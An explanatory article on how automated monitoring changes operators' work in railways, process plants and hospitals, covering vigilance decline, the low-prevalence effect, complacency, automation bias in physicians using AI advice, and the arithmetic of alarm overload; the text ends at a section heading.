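# How automated monitoring changes the operator's job and accountability in high-stakes work

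## What is left for the operator when a machine does the watching?

Automated monitoring uses software or equipment to watch a process, a patient, a place or a vehicle's surroundings, and to report, rank or act on what is detected. It is common in power stations, chemical plants, railway control rooms, cockpits and hospital wards, where people can die if an event is missed. Most of these places still employ an operator, a person who watches the process or the automated system and acts when something goes wrong. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has a long literature on how automated monitoring affects that job. It is about people who watch systems rather than employers who use software to watch their staff.

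Railway signalling shows the change well because old and new methods are both still in use. A signaller decides which train may enter which stretch of track. British signallers first did this by pulling levers connected to the signals and the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or another). Button panels arrived in the 1950s and screens in the 1980s. At a screen without further automation, the signaller sees where each train is, checks where the timetable sends it, whether it is late and whether it will get in another train's way, then chooses a route and sets it with a trackerball. A safety mechanism called the interlocking, whose mechanical form dates from the 1800s, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set.

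Automatic Route Setting, which came into use around 1989, takes over nearly all of this. According to Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, the software downloads the timetable each day and sets the route ahead of each train as it enters the area. When two trains need the same piece of track, it compares their priority, current delay and expected onward movements, and lets through the train whose passage should cause the least weighted delay. The signaller's screen shows a route only after it is set, because the software makes each decision at the moment of carrying it out. The signaller has "no insight into this process", in Balfe's words, but must step in when the software chooses badly, as it tends to when the service is disrupted. Signallers have improvised a way to steer it by placing a "reminder", an on-screen marker meant to protect a blocked line, over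 a signal so that the software cannot set a route there.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured how automation changes railway signallers' work. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked the same half-hour of timetable three times on a training simulator: once by hand, once with "auto-routes" that send every arriving train down a preset path, and once with Automatic Route Setting. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers spent an average of 127 seconds of each fifteen-minute phase setting routes when they worked by hand, and 16 seconds with Automatic Route Setting. Their time sitting back and looking at the screens rose from 22 seconds to 365.

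The simulator's score for keeping to the timetable averaged 85% with Automatic Route Setting and 75% by hand, and it varied less from person to person with the software. Signallers rated their workload aloud every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and it was lowest with the software both before and after the platform closed. But the closure raised workload most sharply with the software, from 1.8 to 3.7, compared with a rise from 4.4 to 5.5 by hand. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers using the software suddenly had to involve themselves in a situation they would have been involved in all along if they had been working manually. The sample was tiny, and the simulator gave a single score for each run, so the experiment cannot show how well anyone handled the disruption itself.

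### Dividing up the work

Monitoring involves several tasks. On a railway, for example, someone has to notice that a train is late, diagnose the cause and what the delay will obstruct, decide which train should go first, intervene by setting or blocking a route, and report the problem to drivers and colleagues. A machine can take over any of these tasks without the others. An operator may end up deciding how to respond to a delay that the machine detected, or only reporting a problem that the machine handled.

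In supervisory control, a machine does the continuous work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined it for unmanned underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Under ordinary remote control, the operator's hand guides every movement of the arm. Under supervisory control, the operator gives an instruction and the computer carries it out. An experimental arm at their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt this way. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position. The program then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance and, if the nut was still on the thread, went back and turned again. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. The operator's job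 had become planning, giving orders, monitoring and stepping in, and only stepping in resembled ordinary remote control.

How much of the thinking has moved to the machine is a further question, to which the term supervisory control gives no answer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed to answer it separately for four stages of work, each of which designers can automate to a low or a high level:

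- **Information acquisition** is the gathering of data. Track sensors that report a train's position do this. At a high level the equipment filters the data, and the operator no longer sees all of it.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean, as when software predicts that two trains will reach a junction together.
- **Decision and action selection** is the choice between alternatives, such as which of the two trains goes first. The level rises as the machine leaves the operator fewer options.
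- **Action implementation** is carrying the choice out. Motors that move the points after a signaller presses a button are an example.

Balfe and colleagues adapted the scheme to the railway. Their division of the work, slightly condensed, shows how little the single word "automated" conveys:

| Stage | Task | By hand | Auto-routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Locate and identify trains | Machine | Machine | Machine |
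| Information analysis | Check route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Decision and action selection | Choose the route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Decision and action selection | Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Action implementation | Set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the jobs in such a table do not simply pass from one column to another and stay the same. The definition in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, makes this change easy to miss, because it describes only a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Earlier interviews with signallers by Balfe's group support the argument. They suggested that signallers' physical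 work had shrunk while their mental work may have grown, because they now had to anticipate the software in order to control it, a task that was not part of the manual job.

The model of stages and levels is a good way to record who does what, but it is a less reliable guide to how the person will fare. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions then don't match what people do in real life. Balfe and colleagues concede that their own version leaves out how understandable the machine is and how much feedback it gives, and Automatic Route Setting is weak on both.

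Noticing, the first step, needs a vocabulary of its own. Whenever a monitoring system checks for an event, such as a dangerous heart rhythm in a patient, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The event is happening | The event is not happening |
|---|---|---|
| **The system gives an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse. A lower alert threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms. When a false alarm sounds, a nurse can go to the bedside and see that the patient is fine. A miss looks the same as a correct rejection because neither produces an alert, so the nurse will find it only by checking on a patient without being prompted. People make fewer of these checks than they should when a machine has been working well, a habit researchers call complacency.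 They also tend to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to report, which is known as automation bias.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves for the operator to do. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument begins with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and want to be rid of them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks that nobody could think how to automate. Human strengths have played no part in the selection. What remains can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. (Designers make errors too, Bainbridge adds, and these can be a major source of operating trouble.)

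The operator is left mainly with watching the automation and taking over when it fails. If the automation is good, the operator rarely takes over and gets little practice at it. An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has spent years watching a plant may be a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall what they use often. They also come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching alone cannot provide. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

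Taking over from the machine is hard as well as rare. If the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and the usual actions may not work. "Ironies of Automation" argues that the operator therefore ought to be more skilled than average and under less load than average. Instead, the operator's skills have faded from disuse, and the emergency increases the load. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. People usually describe an operator who has lost track of the present situation because a machine has been handling it as "out of the loop".

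The operator still has to monitor the machine, which is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published by N. H. Mackworth in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system must therefore do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the company bought the computer to make certain decisions faster, and using more information, than a person can. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable, so Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

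She concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone in continuous control of the process could do. As a result, the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and its strength depends on how well each premise fits a given workplace. She named cases that fall outside it. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice in their ordinary work. Where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, it can shut itself down without waiting for anyone, although an aircraft in flight cannot. Her argument fits the London signallers only in part. Their workload jumped when the platform closed, as she would have expected. But they did better with the software than without it, and they still regularly route trains themselves because it copes poorly with disruption and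 leaves some trains to manual control. Her argument applies most strongly to a machine that works for years without needing help. Only measurement can settle how fast operators' skills fade in that case.

### Three changes that can come separately

Bainbridge describes an operator harmed by several changes at once. Three matter most, and each calls for a different remedy.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, or the removal of the skilled part of a job. A job can lose its skilled part as soon as a new system is switched on, while the loss of ability may take years. Bainbridge used the word for jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring, and she noticed how much this mattered to the people doing them. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. The Christian Science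 Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of Shoshana Zuboff's research, describes pulp mill operators who had once checked the pulp firsthand and now watched a computer. The work was cleaner and safer, but some operators who came to rely completely on the computer could no longer recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it showed up on the screen.

Overload occurs when an operator faces more demands for attention or decisions than they can meet in the time available. Alarms are the obvious source, and Bainbridge was already warning that adding more and more flashing red lights would confuse people.

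The third change turns the operator into a sensor. The person supplies observations or labels that a machine requests, while the machine sets the question and determines how the answer is used. Bainbridge discussed a similar case, in which a computer issues instructions to the operator. She argued that if the operator is only a "transducer", a part that converts one signal into another, the computer might as well drive a more reliable one. Her case differs because the operator carries out the computer's decisions rather than supplying information for them. Not every request from a machine turns the operator into a sensor, and a fuller test has to consider what else the person can see and do.

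Each of the three changes can occur alone. An operator at a chemical plant that has run without trouble for ten years might no longer be able to bring it to a steady state by hand. This is deskilling alone, because alarms are few and the computer never requests anything from the operator. A nurse could be overloaded on a ward where the bedside monitors sound more often than anyone can respond, yet still examine patients all day, keep her clinical judgement and decide for herself what each patient needs. The third change could occur in a remote-assistance centre, where staff give information or advice to driverless vehicles that go on driving themselves. Every ten minutes or so, a stopped car sends an assistant a picture and a query about whether the object in its lane is a plastic bag. The assistant has plenty of time to answer and keeps their driving skills by driving home every evening,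 but the car's software initiates the query and determines whether the car moves.

In practice they often occur together, and one can cause another. For example, Bainbridge described how an operator who is out of practice makes clumsy corrections, then has to make more to undo the first, which adds to the workload at the worst moment. Such an operator has good reason to welcome a machine that prompts them with only simple questions.

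### Responsibility, accountability and liability

All three changes affect what an operator can fairly answer for, which involves three ideas that people blur in everyday speech. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or look after an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome afterwards. Liability is the part of accountability that courts enforce. A signaller may be responsible for a stretch of railway and have to account to an inquiry for a collision there, while the signaller's employer is liable for the damages.

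An employer can easily make an operator responsible for preventing harm, but it is harder to give the operator the ability to prevent it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The paper defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It notes that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise when action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. Automation can weaken either one. The operator of the trouble-free chemical plant still has the controls but has lost much of the understanding, while the remote assistant may understand the scene but have no means of moving the car.

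## Why do careful people miss the failures of a reliable machine?

A nurse or signaller who understands the equipment and has the authority to stop it can still act only on a failure they notice, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone could keep watching long enough to notice one. Experiments have found four problems that affect even competent, motivated people. Their attention declines during a long watch. When they search for something rare, they become quick to decide that it is absent. When they have other work to do, they stop checking a machine that behaves steadily. After a period of only watching, they take longer to work out what is happening when the machine fails. Each finding comes from a different kind of task and may not hold for the others.

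### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching their screens for the "blip" of a submarine. They were well trained and had every reason to try, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review meant to help tank crews.

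Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, published in 1948. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour spells with a half-hour break.

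Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. In another version, participants also had to wait for a telephone call. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, classes both the call and the rest break as interruptions, and notes that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Feedback on their performance did help.

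Observers missed many signals even before their performance declined. The same review reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about thirty signals an hour. In one, people detected around 85% of signals at the start and near 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about what declines as people keep watch. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes an observer's sensitivity (d′) from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a signal from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting one. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report but lost no sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Other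 researchers suggested that observers stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have glanced away. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent work that tries to separate the three explanations. It reports that one experiment found all three effects, but that later experiments using the same approach found only the reluctance and the lapses to be robust.

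Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching should be applied with care, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, and control rooms are busier. "Vigilance and Target Detection" describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline started with the first signal. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the difference. We can safely conclude that long, empty watches are bad for detection, and that half an hour is not a fixed limit for control-room work.

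### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Mackworth's skips were over in a second, but a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so a momentary lapse should do less harm. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction and then examines whether the rarity of a disease is enough on its own to cause misses. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

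Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by having observers search cluttered pictures for a target object. They varied how many of the pictures contained a target without making the pictures any harder. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

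Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criterion shifted by a large margin, 1.8 standard deviations, towards answering "absent", and their sensitivity did not reliably change. They could still tell a target from clutter as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

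A short calculation shows why a careful person would do this. Suppose somebody wants to make as few costly errors as possible. They should answer "present" only when what they see is at least β times as likely with a target as without one, where

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

and p is the share of pictures that contain a target. If the two errors cost the same, β is 1 when half the pictures contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. Now take 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a target, and an observer with a sensitivity of 3. In the simplest version of the theory, that observer misses about 7% of targets when β is 1, much like Wolfe's.

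| Criterion | Targets missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to targets in half the pictures (β = 1) | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| Suited to targets in 1% of the pictures (β = 99) | 51 | 12 | 63 |

Shifting the criterion cuts total errors by nine-tenths but misses half the targets. Wolfe's observers shifted theirs only part of the way. In high-stakes work, though, misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal criterion, β, returns to 1, and the observer should behave as if targets were common. People who have seen hundreds of empty pictures in a row instead drift towards making few errors overall, which is a different goal from missing no targets.

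People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects in each picture and answer "absent" sooner. Some misses happen because people have pressed the same key so many times that they press it again by mistake, and they catch these errors when an experimenter lets them correct their last answer.

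Professional experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. The effect may be worst for the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

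Laboratory studies probably overstate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when experimenters told observers after every picture whether they had been right, which few workplaces do. Most of this feedback confirmed that an empty picture was empty. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that journals passed over weak results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to use.

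Machine failures are also rare targets, and improving the machine makes them rarer. If people miss rare machine errors the way they miss rare weapons in luggage, they will be least likely to catch the few errors that remain. This is an inference, because these experiments involved finding objects in pictures. The evidence on machines comes from other research.

### Trusting a machine that behaves steadily

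Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

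After about twenty minutes, participants detected substantially fewer failures when the routine performed at a constant level than when its performance kept changing. The researchers called this complacency. When they removed the steering and fuel tasks and left only monitoring, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This separates complacency from both earlier mechanisms. The participants missed failures because they had other things to do and had stopped spending time on the gauges. They could see the failures when they looked, and half an hour of monitoring did not wear them out. A trial in which people only check a machine may therefore greatly overstate how well they would catch its failures at work, where a nurse also has six patients to care for and a pilot has a radio to answer.

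Consistent reliability mattered more here than high reliability, since the constant groups included people whose automated routine had consistently low reliability. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to check so seldom, because every look at the gauges takes time from steering, and an operator with a dependable machine should look at it less. To show complacency in the strict sense, a researcher would need to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that real operators look less often. Missed failures alone don't prove complacency, because even an ideal operator would miss some.

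Automation bias is closely related to complacency. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, as when a nurse leaves a deteriorating patient because the monitor is quiet, and commission errors, as when a nurse treats an arrhythmia that the monitor reports only because an electrode is loose. Omission errors look just like complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that commission errors, which can look like mistakes of judgement, also depend on attention, because the person has not properly examined the information that contradicts the machine.

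On their reading of the literature, experts and novices alike show both complacency and automation bias, simple practice does not cure complacency, and training, instructions and teamwork do not prevent automation bias. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which correct computer advice made physicians more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice.

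### Losing track of the situation

Being out of the loop also affects what happens after a person notices a failure. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They varied how much control the participant kept, and then made the expert system fail.

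The researchers also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. People have to think about the map to choose a route themselves, but they can look at the same map without taking much in when a program chooses for them.

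Bainbridge's operators had the same problem with their logs, and the London signallers may have had it when their platform closed. The problem can start within a single session and ends once the person has caught up, whereas a lasting loss of skill would remain the next morning.

An alarm would help a complacent operator by directing them to the right gauge. It would do much less for an operator who is out of the loop, because they would know something was wrong but still have to work out what the system had been doing for the past hour.

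### Physicians with a faulty adviser

Most of the early experiments used simple tasks and volunteers from the general public or a university campus. Two recent trials tested physicians working with AI.

The first of these, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), tested 48 physicians as they classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The governance commentator Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and eighteen (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

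The second pair of figures is more informative than the first. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so a physician who got 58% right there must have overruled it more often than not. Many physicians seem to have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the machine had broken. This matters for safety because rejecting a wrong answer corrects only one diagnosis, and other physicians' patients would be protected if someone reported the fault.

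It is less clear how much of the fall in accuracy the AI caused. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, which could confuse a physician even without AI. Comparison with a group that classified the same mismatched recordings unaided would settle the question. The study also tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the breakdown was far more abrupt than most real ones. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

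The heart-sound trial also tested a popular remedy. Half-formed opinions are easy to abandon, so designers often propose that people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. The physicians who did this were no more accurate overall, and in the last block they did worse, with 52% correct against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes other research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Both results can be true. Committing first may well reduce deference, but it helps only if the first judgement is sound, and in the last block of the trial the physicians were basing theirs on cues that contradicted each other.

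The other trial used written cases. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary reference material or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. (Because they planted the errors themselves, the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o, by now an old model, would have made them.)

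Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the drop in scores on those with errors was about twice as large as these averages suggest. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of each group did so.

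Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed advice induced automation bias. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that wrong information alone may explain the result. A physician who reads a false statement in a textbook, or hears one from a trusted colleague, will also diagnose worse. To show a bias towards machines, a study would have to give other physicians the same false statements from a human source. Another weakness is that both groups received advice, so some of the gap may come from the help that the sound recommendations gave rather than the harm that the flawed ones did. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

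An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), comes close to the test that the objection calls for. The researchers showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made the diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. A post about the study, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, describes the result as a failure to filter inaccurate advice. It adds that designers can change how a machine presents its advice, while nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another.

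Zwaan and her co-authors therefore have a good point about the cause. Qazi's trial does not show that physicians believed the errors because a machine made them, and the chest X-ray experiment suggests that the source hardly matters. But "automation bias" still fits what happened if it only means following a machine's wrong advice, and the problem remains for anyone who relies on physicians to catch a machine's errors. The physicians in the trial had been taught to evaluate such output and had other references available, but they still missed many errors.

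### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If people lose track of what a machine does for them, giving the machine more of the work should make its failures harder to handle. Researchers sometimes call this claim, one of the best known in human factors, the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The claim relies on the degree of automation, which combines the stages and levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens laid out. The degree rises as the machine takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing data, and as it leaves the person less to do within a stage.

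The main evidence is Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though somewhat less consistently. Higher degrees of automation also led to worse performance when the automation failed, and to worse situation awareness. These declines seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. For example, a signaller still has to think about which of two trains should go first if a program only predicts the conflict between them, but not if it also picks the train.

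The results of single experiments can be messier. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people do a changing control task under many divisions of labour between person and computer, with occasional automation failures. Automating the execution of choices helped most in normal running and hurt recovery when the automation failed, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. But people had better situation awareness and less workload when the computer did the choosing, which fits poorly with the idea that the danger begins when the machine starts to select actions.

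Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the claim in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. They argued that designers should not assume that a pattern from simple laboratory tasks carries over to complex work. The concern is reasonable, because a student alone at a screen has a few minutes' practice, one display and one program to watch, whereas a nuclear crew has years of training, written procedures, colleagues, alarms and many independent readings of the same process. Any of these might reveal a failure that the automation hides.

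Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same year that the study had not properly tested the effect. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly agreed with the lumberjack effect. The complaint about routine performance is serious, because a study that measures only one side of a trade-off cannot rule it out. The complaint about sample size applies to nearly all research of this kind, since licensed nuclear crews are scarce and their time is expensive.

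The two positions are closer than they sound in the exchange. The meta-analysis reports an average over mostly simple tasks, and particular workplaces can do better than that average. One reason might be that operators there can see more of what the automation is doing. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, accept that higher levels of automation reduce workload at the risk of missed failures. But they also cite a nuclear power study in which operators supervised better when the display showed them which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. The degree of automation doesn't measure this visibility, so two systems could do the same share of the work even if one showed operators its workings and the other was as opaque as Automatic Route Setting.

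The type of failure probably matters too. If an automatic controller switches itself off with a loud alarm, the crew has to take over, but if it keeps running on a faulty sensor, they first have to notice the fault. Experiments on complacency suggest that operators will be worse at noticing after a long period of reliable operation. Such a period is hard to reproduce in a simulator, where operators expect something to go wrong. That expectation may be the largest single difference between a test and an ordinary night shift.

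An experiment could settle the dispute by having the same professional crews run the same simulated plant at several degrees of automation, with equally informative displays at each. It would measure both routine work and recovery from failures, including failures that the automation does not announce and that come after enough uneventful hours for the crew to stop expecting them. Until someone runs it, designers have good evidence for the trade-off between routine work and recovery in simple tasks with one operator, but only weak evidence either way for an experienced crew in a control room.

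## What happens when there are more alerts than people can examine?

Alarms spare people long periods of uneventful monitoring, which they do badly, but an alarm helps only if somebody has time to investigate it. Many operators receive more alerts than they can examine, so they leave some unanswered, and one of those may be important. In hospitals, this commonly leads to alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear hundreds of alarms, most of them false or unimportant, respond more slowly or stop responding. Poor equipment causes some of the excess alerts, but an accurate detector can also produce too many when the event it looks for is rare.

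### The arithmetic of rare events

Take a detector that screens 10,000 cases, of which 10 are real. It catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average that makes 9.5 true alerts and 499.5 false ones, about 509 in all, so only 1.9% of the alerts are true. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. In general,

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of cases that are real, s is the share of real cases the detector catches, and f is the share of other cases it wrongly flags. When p is very small, nearly all the alerts come from the f term. A perfect catch rate would raise the PPV in the example only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 8.7%.

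At two minutes each, the 509 alerts take 17 hours to examine, which is more than two eight-hour shifts. An operator can examine 240 in one shift. If the true alerts are randomly mixed with the false ones, the operator reaches, on average, fewer than half of the true alerts.

| Detector | Alerts | True alerts | PPV | Time to examine all | Real events found in one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 509 | 9.5 | 1.9% | 17.0 hours | 4.5 |
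| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% | 3.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 108 | 8.0 | 7.4% | 3.6 hours | 8.0 |

An operator can therefore find nearly twice as many real events with a detector that catches only 80% of them as with one that catches 95% but raises five times as many false alarms. A buyer who compared only catch rates would choose the worse detector. The table's figures are optimistic because the operator in this example recognises every true alert they examine. Putting the likeliest alerts first in the queue would also help, to the extent that the ranking is accurate.

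### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

With the first detector in the table, the operator examines 54 alerts and spends 107 minutes for each real event found. Examining an alert is worthwhile if

PPV × (harm prevented by catching a real event) > (cost of the time it takes)

Most people would gladly spend 107 minutes of staff time to prevent a death, but a nurse on a full ward has to take those minutes from other patients. Letting a doubtful alarm sound while she finishes giving somebody a drug may be her best option. The hospital could still do better by hiring another nurse or reducing false alarms.

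This defence of ignoring alerts depends on knowing how often they are true, which is hard to learn on the job. An operator who examined fifty alerts with a PPV of 1.9% would have a 39% chance of finding all of them false, so it is hard to tell from experience alone whether a kind of alert is rarely true or never true.

In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when a system gives an alert, and reliance, which is taking no precautions while it stays silent. Alerts and silence deserve different amounts of trust. In the example, the 9,491 cases without an alert contain half a real event on average, or one in about 19,000, so an operator could sensibly be slow to answer this detector's alerts and still never check a silent case. But if someone leaves the alerts unanswered and also stays away from the patient because a monitor is attached, the monitor doesn't protect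 the patient. Compliance and reliance also affect each other. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that frequent false alarms damaged both.

A widely used hospital model gave mostly false alerts and missed most of the patients it was meant to find. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, sells software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave alerts in 18% of the stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were true, six times the rate in the worked example. But 5% of the patients without an alert also had sepsis, hardly less than the 7% among all patients, so a physician could learn very little from the absence of an alert.

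Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan figures describe an older product. Later work at Michigan raised a further problem with judging such models: they score better when researchers count predictions made after clinicians have already begun to suspect sepsis. An alert that arrives then adds to the pile without telling anyone much. (Duke University's hospital had nurses screen the alerts from its own sepsis model before they called a physician.)

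### Alarms at the bedside

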